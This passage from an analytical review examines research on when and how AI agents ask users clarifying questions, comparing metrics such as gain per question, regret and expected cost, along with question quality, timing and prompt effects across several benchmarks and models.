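| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79.0% | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73.0% | −1.0 | 0.00 |

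All five models have since given way to newer ones.

On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97 percent of attempts and gained 32 points, or 0.07 points per question. The test has 100 tasks, so one point is one task, and GPT-5.2 needed about 14 questions for each additional task it completed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained 32 points, but at 0.17 points per question, or about 6 questions per additional task. This suggests that GPT-5.2 could probably have dropped many of its questions without losing any of its gain.

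On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro asked in 18 percent of attempts and had the highest gain per question in the table, 0.24, but its total gain was 4.8 points, compared with 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. An agent can raise its gain per question by asking only when the answer is almost certain to help, but it then skips every question with a smaller but worthwhile benefit. If the first question on a task saves the user an hour and the second saves 20 minutes, an agent that stops after the first saves more time per question, but a user who can answer in two minutes would want both.

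On TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.5 asked about 159 questions in all and Gemini 3 Pro about 49, estimated from the share of attempts with a question and the average number of questions in those attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore asked about 110 more questions and completed two more of the 85 tasks. Its behaviour would be preferable only if completing one more task justified asking more than about 55 extra questions, and a difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. Ranking agents by gain per question makes sense when the number of questions is limited, for example when one expert can answer 50 questions a day and has more tasks waiting than those 50 can cover.

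The same counts cast doubt on the value of 0.24. Gaining 4.8 points from 49 questions gives about 0.10, which is lower than any value on MCP-Atlas except GPT-5.2's. The other values for TheAgentCompany also come out at roughly half those in the table. Gemini 3 Pro still ranks first on these tasks, but probably not across the whole benchmark, though Pu and colleagues claim it does. Another table in the paper gives the same model's gain on MCP-Atlas as 31 points instead of 26, and 0.16 fits 31 better.

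The score also depends on the number of tasks in the test, because adding tasks raises the number of questions but not the gain in percentage points. If Pu and colleagues had used 200 MCP-Atlas tasks instead of 100 and every agent had behaved the same way, each gain per question would have been half as large. Dividing by the average number of questions per task would avoid this.

Chance has a large influence when an agent asks few questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash asked none, but the share of checkpoints it passed was 7 points higher when a user was available, so answers cannot have caused the improvement. GPT-5.2's 22-point gain on the same benchmark came entirely from the 31 tasks labelled outcome-critical, apparently based on GPT-5.2's own failures. Some of these tasks would probably have succeeded in a second set of attempts even without a question, so the gain is likely somewhat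 too high.

On complete tasks, gain per question is defined as long as the agent asks something, which is an improvement on Ask-F1. But answers don't improve the results on these tasks, so an agent should score about zero whether it asks one needless question per task or twenty. In a test that mixes complete and incomplete tasks, needless questions do lower the score, because they add to the question count without improving the results.

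### Regret against a reference planner

Ta and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking a clarifying question from the benefit of asking it, instead of dividing one by the other. Their benchmark, RegretBench, published in July 2026, contains 6,287 ambiguous questions of fact and 377 product searches. One question, about the main actors in the film *Red Dust*, is ambiguous because several films have that title.

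Each task comes with a list of possible intents and the attributes that distinguish them, such as the year of the film. The benchmark chooses one intent at random, with equal probabilities, and hides it from the model. The model then writes freely, and the benchmark's software matches each question to one of the attributes. If the model asks for the year, a simulated user gives it. If a question doesn't correspond to any attribute, the software marks it as unsupported and the model learns nothing. After at most five questions, the model must answer. The reward for the whole conversation is

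*R* = *U* − *C* − *P*.

*U* is 1 if the model settles on the hidden intent and 0 otherwise. (This *U* is not the unnecessary-question rate.) *C* is the number of tokens the model writes, multiplied by a fixed weight. *P* is the sum of penalties for unsupported questions, unclear or contradictory replies from the user, questions asked after the intent is clear, and failing to answer before the limit.

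Regret compares this reward with that of a reference planner, a program that works directly with the list of intents and attributes:

regret = planner's reward − model's reward

Tasks differ in how much a question can help, so Ta and colleagues also divide the regret on each task by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer. A normalized regret of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means it did no better than an agent that answers at once.

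The table shows some of the results on questions of fact with a cooperative user.

| Model | Reward | Normalized regret | Correct intent | Questions per task | Token cost | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.66 | 0.56 | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reasoning | 0.62 | 0.64 | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
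| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 | 0.74 | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.44 | 0.97 | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| K2-V2 | 0.27 | 1.02 | 39.1% | 0.002 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| K2Think V2 | −4.24 | 8.75 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 4.58 | 0.48 |

Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 identified the intent equally often, but Llama 4 Scout asked almost twice as many questions and earned a third less reward. Its normalized regret of 0.97 means that, under the benchmark's scoring, asking questions earned it hardly more than answering immediately would have. K2-V2 almost never asked, and its normalized regret is close to 1, as expected from the definition. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, nearly tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro because its shorter conversations and fewer penalties offset its lower accuracy.

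Some of the published numbers may be wrong. *U* − *C* − *P* should equal the reward, and does for most models, but not for K2-V2 or K2Think V2. The penalties published for GPT-5.4 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super appear to be ten times too high.

How much a message counts against a wrong answer in this score depends on the token weight, which the paper doesn't state. GPT-4.1 lost about 0.05 per message, counting the final answer as a message, so a wrong answer lowers the score as much as about 20 messages. K2Think V2 lost about 0.9 per message. It must have written far more text in each one, perhaps because the count includes its reasoning. A user who never sees the reasoning would mind only the wait. K2Think V2 did ask too many questions, but most of its negative reward comes from the token penalty.

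#### The limits of the planner

Adding each model's regret to its reward gives the planner's reward, which is between 0.995 and 0.999 for nearly every model. The planner therefore almost always finds the intent and loses almost no reward in the process. Ta and colleagues say that it uses the same cost function as the models, but even the model that lost the least reward to token use lost 0.10. A model that identified every intent, never incurred a penalty and wrote as little as that one would still have a regret of about 0.1, so any model that has to write sentences is unlikely to get close to zero.

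If a planner always earns about 1, regret is roughly 1 minus the reward, so the two give almost the same ranking. Normalized regret is more useful because it accounts for how much an agent could gain from clarification on each task.

The planner also starts with the complete list of possible intents and the attributes that separate them, while a model must generate both. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that the matching software can mark a useful question as unsupported and so penalize the model for a question the planner could never have asked. They describe regret as relative to the benchmark and don't claim that the planner is the best possible conversationalist.

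RegretBench has no complete tasks either, so it can't show whether a model asks questions even when a request is complete. Ta and colleagues kept only requests whose wording is visibly ambiguous and dropped those with one dominant reading, such as a question about what Neymar is known for. The penalty for redundant questions applies only after the model has resolved a real ambiguity.

The ranking also changes with the user and the kind of task. With a cooperative user, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick both scored about 0.57. With a user who gave vague replies, Qwen fell to 0.43 and Llama to 0.53. Grok 4.1 Fast did at least as well as both on factual questions but scored −0.06 on product searches, where the other two scored 0.43 and 0.47.

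### Expected cost

A developer who knows both error rates can state the exchange rate openly. Let *s* be the share of requests that are incomplete, *L* the loss from a missed question and *c* the cost of asking on one task. As before, *M* is the missed-question rate and *U* the unnecessary-question rate. The expected cost per task is

*sML* + *c*[*s*(1 − *M*) + (1 − *s*)*U*].

The first term is the loss from missed questions. The square brackets contain the share of all tasks on which the agent asks. Necessary questions count against the agent too, because the user has to answer them. The formula assumes that every missed question leads to a wrong result and every answer is usable. If guesses are sometimes right, *L* should be multiplied by the chance that they are wrong.

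Results for Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model long since replaced, show how much depends on *s*. In the software test, its *U* rose from 0 to 24 percent and its *M* fell from 81 to 9 percent with moderate encouragement instead of neutral instructions.

Suppose half of the requests are incomplete, a missed question carries a penalty of 10, and each question asked carries a penalty of 1. With neutral instructions, the expected penalty per task is 0.5 × 0.81 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.19, or 4.15. With moderate encouragement to ask questions, it is 0.5 × 0.09 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 1.03, which is three quarters lower.

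If only 2 percent of requests are incomplete and a missed question carries a penalty of 5, the average penalty is 0.08 with neutral instructions and 0.26 with encouragement. The ranking reverses, although the model and its error rates are the same, because the encouraged agent asks on nearly a quarter of the complete requests, which now make up 98 percent of the total.

Three other agents help to put these numbers in context:

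| Agent | Half incomplete, *L* = 10, *c* = 1 | 2% incomplete, *L* = 5, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks (hypothetical) | 5.00 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, neutral | 4.15 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate encouragement | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong encouragement | 1.33 | 0.06 |
| Always asks (hypothetical) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best discrimination in the software test, 79 points, but in the first column it does worse than an agent that asks every time without reading the request. When half of the requests are incomplete and a mistake is penalized ten times as heavily as a question, missing 18 percent of the necessary questions adds more to the penalty than asking all the unnecessary ones. In the second column, Claude Sonnet 4 has the lowest penalty of the five because it can tell complete requests from incomplete ones, though the penalty for an agent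 that never asks is only 0.04 higher.

#### Where the ranking reverses

Suppose an agent has two settings, and the second lowers the missed-question rate from *M*₁ to *M*₂ but raises the unnecessary-question rate from *U*₁ to *U*₂. The second setting is cheaper when

*s*(*M*₁ − *M*₂)(*L* − *c*) > (1 − *s*)(*U*₂ − *U*₁)*c*.

The left side is the benefit of the additional necessary questions, each of which avoids *L* but costs *c*. The right side is the price of the additional unnecessary ones. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate encouragement avoids 72 points of missed questions and adds 24 points of unnecessary ones. The share of incomplete requests above which it pays depends on how serious a mistake is:

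| Loss from a missed question, as a multiple of the cost of asking | Encouragement pays if incomplete requests exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 3.6% |
| 30 | 1.1% |

The tests by Stoisser and colleagues allow the same calculation for GPT-5.4. On tasks with an unclear prediction target, permissive instructions gave it an unnecessary-question rate of 65 percent and a missed-question rate of 6 percent, while conservative instructions gave rates of 4 and 67 percent. Both rates changed by 61 points, so these terms cancel and the condition becomes *s* > *c*/*L*. If a mistake is ten times as bad as a question, the permissive instructions are better when more than 10 percent of requests are incomplete. The same threshold applies to a choice between always asking and never asking, because discrimination, the ability to tell incomplete requests from complete ones, doesn't change in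 that case either.

Accuracy on a balanced test is a special case of expected cost. If half of the requests are incomplete and *L* is twice *c*, the expected cost is *c*(1.5 − accuracy), so the agent with the highest accuracy has the lowest expected cost. A developer who picks an agent by its accuracy on such a test therefore in effect assumes that half of all users leave out something essential and that a wrong result is only twice as bad as a question. The second assumption is almost certainly wrong for an agent that works overnight and sends letters to customers.

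#### How far to trust the result

Benchmarks can supply *U* and *M* if they include complete tasks, but the developer has to find *s*, *L* and *c* for their product. *M* is also likely to be higher in use than in the software test, where the gaps were easy to spot.

When few requests are incomplete, measurement errors in *U* matter most. With moderate encouragement and 2 percent of requests incomplete, questions on complete tasks account for 90 percent of Claude Sonnet 3.5's expected loss. Mislabelled complete tasks could therefore distort the result considerably, while even a large error in *M* would hardly change it. The measured rate of zero under neutral instructions is less of a problem. If the model asked no questions on about 250 complete issues, its true rate is probably below 1.2 percent, which would raise the expected loss from 0.08 to at most 0.10, still well below 0.26.

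Unusable answers reduce the advantage of asking. Suppose only 60 percent of answers supply the missing information, and the agent otherwise makes the same mistake it would have made without asking. This adds the term *s*(1 − *M*) × 0.4 × *L* to the formula. With half of the requests incomplete and *L* at 10, the expected loss rises from 1.03 to 2.85 under moderate encouragement and from 4.15 to 4.53 under neutral instructions. Encouragement is still better, but an agent that asked vaguer questions could lose most of the remaining advantage.

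## Whether agents ask the right questions

An agent that rightly decides to ask can still ask a useless question. A useful one has four properties:

- It targets a real gap, meaning something that is missing and would change the result.
- The agent could not have found the answer itself.
- The user can answer it.
- It comes while the answer can still change the work.

The manager's overnight job, in which the agent lists the top customers, writes to each one and mails the letters, gives a good and a bad example of each:

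| Property | Good question | Bad question |
|---|---|---|
| Targets a real gap | "Should I rank by revenue or by orders?" when the request doesn't say | "Do you want a spreadsheet?" when the request asks for one |
| The agent can't find the answer | "Is the dinner meant to thank big spenders or frequent buyers?" | "Which folder holds the invoices?" when the agent can search the drive |
| The user can answer | "Should I leave out customers who owe us money?" | "Should I join the tables on account ID or billing ID?" |
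| Comes in time | "Should the letter mention the date?" before the agent writes the first letter | The same question after the agent has mailed them |

The bad questions also fail the rule that a question is worth asking when *apL* exceeds *c*. The chance of a wrong guess, *p*, is zero for the spreadsheet. Searching for the invoices is less trouble than interrupting someone. The manager probably can't give a usable answer about table joins, so *a* is close to zero. After the letters go out, the answer can no longer prevent the loss *L*. Precision in Ask-F1 and gain per question can show that an agent asks poor questions, but not which property the questions lack.

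### Exploring the code before asking

In one part of their Ambig-SWE experiments, Vijayvargiya and colleagues told every agent that the user had hidden details and that it must ask for them. Each agent could send the simulated user up to three messages about a shortened software issue, and each message could contain several questions.

To measure what the agents learned, they used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They embedded the shortened issue, then embedded everything the agent knew after the conversation, and calculated

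information gain = 1 − cos(before, after).

The result is zero if the answers added nothing and grows as the content moves away from the original summary.

| Model | Questions per issue | Information gain | Issues on which the user supplied file locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.02 | 0.179 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.03 | 0.171 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.80 | 0.136 | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.49 | 0.135 | 25% |
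| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.61 | 0.101 | 30% |

Claude Sonnet 4 asked a third fewer questions than Qwen 3 Coder and obtained almost as much information. The paper describes their success rates as similar, at 41.8 percent for Claude and 46 percent for Qwen, but its breakdown by file location implies rates of about 62 percent for Claude and 55 percent for Qwen. Neither pair of figures suggests that Qwen's extra questions gave it a large advantage.

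The Claude Sonnet models asked few questions, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute to their exploring the code first and asking only about what they couldn't find there. For example, one issue said that a method failed on byte input but didn't name the method, so Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which one it was. Qwen 3 Coder and DeepSeek-V2 asked questions immediately, including some about details they could have found in the code. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where to find a class named in the issue, which it could have located with a text search.

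The comparison is not quite fair to Qwen. The prompt told all the agents to ask first and explore afterwards, but the Claude Sonnet models didn't keep to that order. Qwen asked hardly any questions under the ordinary prompt, so the researchers gave it a separate opening phase in which it could write only questions. It might have asked fewer than six questions if it could have looked at the code first.

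How well an agent searches also affects whether it could have found an answer itself. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13 percent of issues when the user told it which files to change and 5 percent when the user did not. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67 and 61 percent, respectively. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when told which files to change, and in its logs, it searched the code again for files the user had just named. The agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of issues may differ in difficulty.

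Information gain is a crude measure, because an answer about a trivial detail can move the embedding as far as one that identifies the bug. The researchers also measured how close each agent's final knowledge came to the full issue, and the models hardly differed. They argue that a full issue contains links, formatting and chatter that nobody needs to recover. That is plausible, but the ranking then depends on which measure is used. The models also differed little when GPT-4o scored the user's answers from 1 to 5 for specificity and novelty. Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.58 and all the others about 4.

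Agents that learn the same amount can still get different results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 had almost identical information gain, but Sonnet solved 39.6 percent of the issues and Haiku solved 26.8 percent.

### Which missing details matter most

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, tried to find out which kinds of missing information in a software issue most harm an agent's performance. They took expert reviewers' complaints about 112 issues the reviewers had judged seriously incomplete and sorted them into six categories of missing information. GPT-5 then rewrote each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified three times, removing information from a random selection of the categories each time. The researchers ran an agent based on Seed OSS 36B, an open model from 2025, on 700 of the 1,500 rewrites. It solved 23.7 percent of them, compared with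 43.8 percent when it had the full issues.

They divided this loss among the categories using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose a statistical model predicts a 20 percent chance of success with neither an error message nor a software version, 40 percent with only the message, 25 percent with only the version and 50 percent with both. Adding the message raises the prediction by 20 points if it is added first and by 25 if it is added after the version. Its Shapley value is the average, 22.5 points. The version's is 7.5, and the two values add up to the full 30-point improvement.

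The researchers trained three such models to predict success from which categories were present, and averaged the absolute Shapley values. Scaled to add up to 1, the results are:

| Missing information | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message or stack trace | 0.340 |
| Implementation details | Which function to change, and how | 0.184 |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 0.163 |
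| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 0.143 |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 0.105 |
| External references | The content of a linked API page | 0.065 |

Error messages plausibly rank first, since they often give the file and line where the program failed. The rest of the order is much less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers call the ranking an indicative trend. The ranking also uses absolute values, so a category could rank high even if supplying that information made success less likely.

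The prediction models may also be weaker than they look. The paper reports accuracy above 80 percent, against a baseline of 52 percent for always predicting the more common outcome. But the agent failed on 76 percent of the rewrites, so if the models were trained on those 700 runs, always predicting failure would be right 76 percent of the time.

The paper also argues that the details people most often leave out are not the ones that matter most, but the two figures this depends on are swapped between its text and its table. In the text, 65 percent of the incomplete issues lack the expected behaviour and 33 percent lack error information. If the table is right, error information is both the most commonly missing category and the most important one, which largely undermines the argument.

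The information most worth asking for varies with the kind of work. Pu and colleagues sorted their incomplete tasks by what was missing. On MCP-Atlas, the benchmark for using connected tools, access to a user raised the five models' success rates by 27 to 45 percentage points when the task lacked a data source or a constraint such as a date range. When it lacked background knowledge, the models already succeeded at least 75 percent of the time without a user, and access to one added at most 17 points.

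### What makes a question answerable

Error information may be the most valuable category, but few users could answer a question about it such as "What internal error-handling logic failed?" To study this, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 of the shortened issues. GPT-5 then compared each question with both versions of the issue. It labelled a question answerable if only the full version contained the answer, redundant if the shortened version already did, and unanswerable if neither did.

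They then searched for features that were more common in answerable questions than in unanswerable ones and grouped them into four themes:

| Advice | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the user has | Share the stack trace | What is the middleware execution order? |
| Ask for a precise value | Which Python version? | What is the optimal version? |
| Keep the request small | Provide a 10-line script that shows the problem | Describe your entire architecture |
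| Ask for something the user can do | Run the tests and share the output | What would happen if you refactored? |

The advice is sensible, but the measured differences are small, and 9 of the 60 listed features are not marked as statistically significant in the appendix.

The definition of "answerable" is also narrower than the everyday one, because it depends on what one person happened to write in a bug report. If a user never ran the tests, the judge would label a question about the results unanswerable, even though the user could run them when asked. The judge would label a request for a 10-line script answerable if the original report included one, even though a user without such a script might need half an hour to write it. The test is therefore a poor measure of *c*, the effort of answering.

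### A small model trained on these findings

The researchers used both findings to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that only writes questions. It reads the shortened issue and writes its questions in one batch, a simulated user answers them, and the Seed OSS agent does the work with the answers in hand. CLARITI began as Qwen3 8B. It first learned from 3,000 examples of incomplete issues with suitable questions, and then from reinforcement learning on 1,000 more issues, in which a judge model scored its questions in four stages:

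1. **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer.
2. **Diversity:** the share that don't resemble another question in the batch or recent questions about other issues.
3. **Answerability:** the share that the full issue answers.
4. **Relevance:** the average weight of the categories the questions target, based on the Shapley values.

The reward is the average of the four scores. A batch that scores below 0.5 in either of the first two stages gets zero for every later stage. The order matters because a redundant question is easy to answer. Without the first stage, the model could read that a build fails with exit code 1, ask what the exit code was, and earn a high answerability score. The second stage discourages stock questions that would suit almost any bug report.

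The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 issues from projects not in its training data. They also tested versions trained without parts of the reward. The table is sorted by the number of questions.

| Source of the questions | Questions per issue | Answerable | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 38% | 24.2% |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 2.2 | 39% | 32.0% |
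| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 2.5 | 34% | 24.4% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 34% | 29.6% |
| None needed (full issue) | – | – | 41.6% |

CLARITI asked 41 percent fewer questions than GPT-5, a 2025 model since replaced by newer ones, and their success differed by only three issues out of 250. The paper reports that CLARITI reaches 88 percent of the success rate with full issues, but the agent reaches more than half of that rate without asking anything. CLARITI's questions closed 75 percent of the gap between the success rates with no questions and with full issues, and GPT-5's closed 69 percent.

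CLARITI did this with fewer questions and fewer answers. Only about 1.1 of its questions per issue were answerable, compared with 1.9 of GPT-5's. It probably needed fewer answers because 26 percent of its questions were about error information, compared with 10 percent of GPT-5's. For an issue about stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI first asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing, which most people reporting such a bug wouldn't know.

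CLARITI's priorities don't fully follow the weights, though. It asked about implementation details, which have the second-highest weight, less often than GPT-5 did.

Training without the answerability reward left the agent solving 24.4 percent of tasks, barely more than the 22.4 percent it solved with no questions. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's input. Their figures don't quite support this, because the agent still did slightly better with the questions than without them. Poor answerability also can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 nano had an equally low share of answerable questions and its agent solved 29.6 percent.

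CLARITI also never looks at the code. Its training counts a question as redundant only if the text of the issue contains the answer, so the reward doesn't discourage questions that the agent could answer by searching the project. The researchers also found that CLARITI struggles with gaps that only someone who understands the code would notice, and that GPT-5 is better at these.

### Common faults in agents' questions

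Pu and colleagues took a more direct approach by having a language model read trials in which agents had asked the user something. The model checked each trial for seven kinds of failure and could mark more than one. The table shows five of the seven kinds.

| Model | Trials | Question quality | Targeting | Over-clarification | Under-clarification | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 188 | 63% | 39% | 15% | 25% | 2% |
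| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 77% | 46% | 22% | 25% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 132 | 45% | 35% | 8% | 31% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 52% | 36% | 12% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 97% | 47% | 38% | 21% | 4% |

The most common fault was poor question quality, mainly because agents asked for several things in one compound question. The judge flagged 97 percent of GPT-5.2's trials for question quality, but some of the flagged questions may have been reasonable. Tasks in this benchmark lack one or two pieces of information, so an agent may well need two answers and be right to ask for both at once. A compound question becomes a problem when the user answers only part of it, or when each part takes separate work to answer.

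The over-clarification figures are closer to what users would complain about. The judge rated GPT-5.2 as asking too much in 38 percent of its trials, more than four times the rate for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers had removed something from each task, so the figure covers superfluous questions asked alongside or instead of needed ones. It doesn't measure how often the model asks questions when a request is complete.

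The under-clarification figures exclude trials in which the agent never asked a question, which are the clearest cases. When Pu and colleagues looked only at failed tasks, the share of trials flagged for asking too little rose from 26 to 48 percent across all models. They suggest that poor questions may explain why access to a user doesn't fully restore performance. They may be right, but after a failure, a judge can also more easily think of a question the agent should have asked.

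A language model assigned all of these labels, and the line between a thorough question and an excessive one is partly a matter of taste. The model judged the timing of questions to be a problem in at most 4 percent of trials, but timing is especially hard to judge from a transcript, which doesn't show how the trial would have gone if the agent had received the same answer ten steps earlier.

### How long an answer stays useful

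Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested how the timing of clarification affects agents. They took 84 of Pu and colleagues' incomplete tasks, removed the agents' ability to ask questions, and supplied the missing information themselves, typically in a message beginning "By the way, I should have mentioned". The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the number of actions the same model usually needed with the complete task. For comparison, the agents also did each task with the complete prompt and with the incomplete prompt and no added information. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2, all since replaced by newer ones.

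The table gives the share of model and task pairs that succeeded in at least one of three attempts. A missing goal might be the output format, and a missing input might be the location of the data.

| When the information arrives | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original prompt | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
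| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal lost most of its value between 10 and 30 percent of the way through a task. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, but the agents assumed a different file format. An early correction fixed this immediately. When the correction came halfway through, most of the models had to discard three to five actions.

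The evidence for this sharp early window comes from 18 model and task pairs, of which 14 succeeded with the early message and 9 with the later one. The runs were also short, at 6 to 20 actions, so the 10 percent mark fell after the first or second action. The finding is therefore that these agents needed to know the goal almost from the start.

According to the paper's abstract, an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, whatever is missing. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this. When the goal, an input or a constraint was missing, even an answer 90 percent of the way through was better than none. On MCP-Atlas, the only case where an answer was sizeably worse than none was a missing input supplied at 90 percent, and the difference was about two pairs out of 28. TheAgentCompany, the third benchmark, is little help here because the agents succeeded on at most 29 percent of its tasks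 even with complete prompts.

The two benchmarks probably differ because code is easy to revise. Gulati and colleagues propose that the value of an answer at time *t* is limited by how far the agent has committed itself:

value at *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

They define *C*(*t*) as the fraction of the actions so far that depend on the missing information. Taken literally, this can't be right, because if the agent's first action depends on the goal, *C* is 1 after one step and the answer is worthless, although nearly all the work lies ahead. The formula makes more sense if *C* is the share of the whole job that the agent can no longer change. That share stays low while the letters are drafts and rises to 1 when the manager's agent mails them.

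Late answers also waste work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that didn't appear in runs with the complete prompt rose from 0 percent for the earliest messages to 22 percent for the latest. The researchers treat this as an upper limit on wasted work, because some of those actions were useful exploration.

#### When agents ask by themselves

Gulati and colleagues then gave three of the models a tool for asking questions and ran each 100 times on office tasks with missing information. The prompt warned that critical information might be absent and told the agents to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judging by the MCP-Atlas results, these questions came too late to help when the goal was missing, though perhaps in time when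 an input was missing.

The paper calls GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier because it asked questions on 52 percent of tasks. But every task was incomplete, so if each one needed a question, the model failed to ask on almost half of them. Pu and colleagues reported 87 percent for the same model and benchmark, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the set-up and the choice of tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11 percent of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3 percent. The researchers suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than their number, but their experiment could hardly show this because the simulated user answered any question, vague or precise, with the missing information.

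#### Exploring first or asking early

An agent can follow both the advice to explore before asking and the advice to ask early, because reading files doesn't commit it to anything. If the manager's agent spends its first ten actions looking for a reporting guide, an answer about the ranking will be just as useful afterwards, provided the manager is still at work to give it. The agent only has to ask before the first action that depends on the answer, as Huang and colleagues advise.

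When the request doesn't say who the letters are for or what they should achieve, the agent can ask at once, because the files are unlikely to contain that information. When the request leaves out a data source, the agent has reason to look before asking, since it may find the source within a few steps.

### Are fewer questions better?

A low number of questions is not a reliable sign of quality. Claude Sonnet 4 and CLARITI both did well with fewer questions than their rivals, but Llama 3.1 70B asked the fewest in the Ambig-SWE comparison and learned the least, partly because it asked things like whether there were any known workarounds. Before reinforcement learning, CLARITI asked only 1.5 questions per issue. Those questions were slightly more answerable than its later ones, but the agent solved barely more issues than with no questions. Reinforcement learning doubled the number of questions,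 and success rose by more than 12 points.

Neither the number of questions nor the share that users can answer predicts how much the questions help. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano each asked about five questions per issue, but the agent solved 6 percentage points more issues with GPT-5's questions. With each of CLARITI's two partial versions, the agent received about 0.85 answerable questions per issue, but it solved 24.4 percent of issues with one version and 32 percent with the other.

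Counting questions is unreliable because a single question can give the user several things to look up. In the PDF example, GPT-5 nano's third question asked for the build commands, the use of a Makefile, the sequence of file conversions and any custom scripts. A developer who rewarded an agent for asking fewer questions might get longer ones.

A fairer test would keep the agent and its tasks the same and change only the questions. Deng and colleagues came closest to this. They raised the limit on how many questions one agent could ask, and its success rate rose and then levelled off, but they didn't control which questions the agent dropped. Researchers could take a batch of questions, withhold one answer at a time and rerun the task. If withholding an answer makes no difference over many runs, the agent didn't need to ask that question.

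## How prompts and surrounding software change the rate of asking

A developer can make an agent ask more or fewer questions without retraining the model, by changing its instructions, adding a step that looks for gaps in the request, or running the model in a different harness. Each change can affect how readily the agent asks, how well it distinguishes incomplete requests from complete ones, or both. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' software test, for example, stronger encouragement to ask made Claude Sonnet 4 better at choosing which issues to ask about, but it made Llama 3.1 70B ask about nearly everything. Separating the two effects requires knowing how often the agent asks when the request is already complete, which few experiments on prompts and harnesses report.

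### Telling the agent how busy the user is

Pu and colleagues tested whether an agent asks less when it has reason to think the user is short of time. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, since replaced by newer models, three times on each of their 100 incomplete MCP-Atlas tasks. In its basic instructions, they told it that the task might lack critical information and that it should ask for missing details. In three of the four conditions, they added a note about the user. The table shows how much having a user raised the average share of checkpoints the agent passed.

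| Note about the user | Added instruction | Questions in 300 trials | Gain in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting in a live session to answer | Do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on other things, but available | Ask if you lack necessary information | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy, not to be disturbed | Interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

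The agent asked the busy user less than half as many questions as the waiting user. Each question to the busy user brought more progress (0.13 points compared with 0.09), so the agent seems to have dropped many of its less useful questions. But it made 8.9 points less progress overall with the busy user.

Whether the extra progress justifies the extra questions depends on the user's time. The waiting user answered about 0.47 more questions per trial, and the agent got 8.9 percent of a task further. If a finished task saves the user an hour and partial progress saves a proportional amount, the extra questions were worth asking as long as each took less than about 11 minutes to answer. Even a truly busy executive might have preferred to answer most of them.

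Each note both describes the user and tells the agent when to ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have taken the user's time into account, or it may just have followed the instruction not to interrupt. An experiment that changed the description but kept the instruction fixed could separate these explanations.

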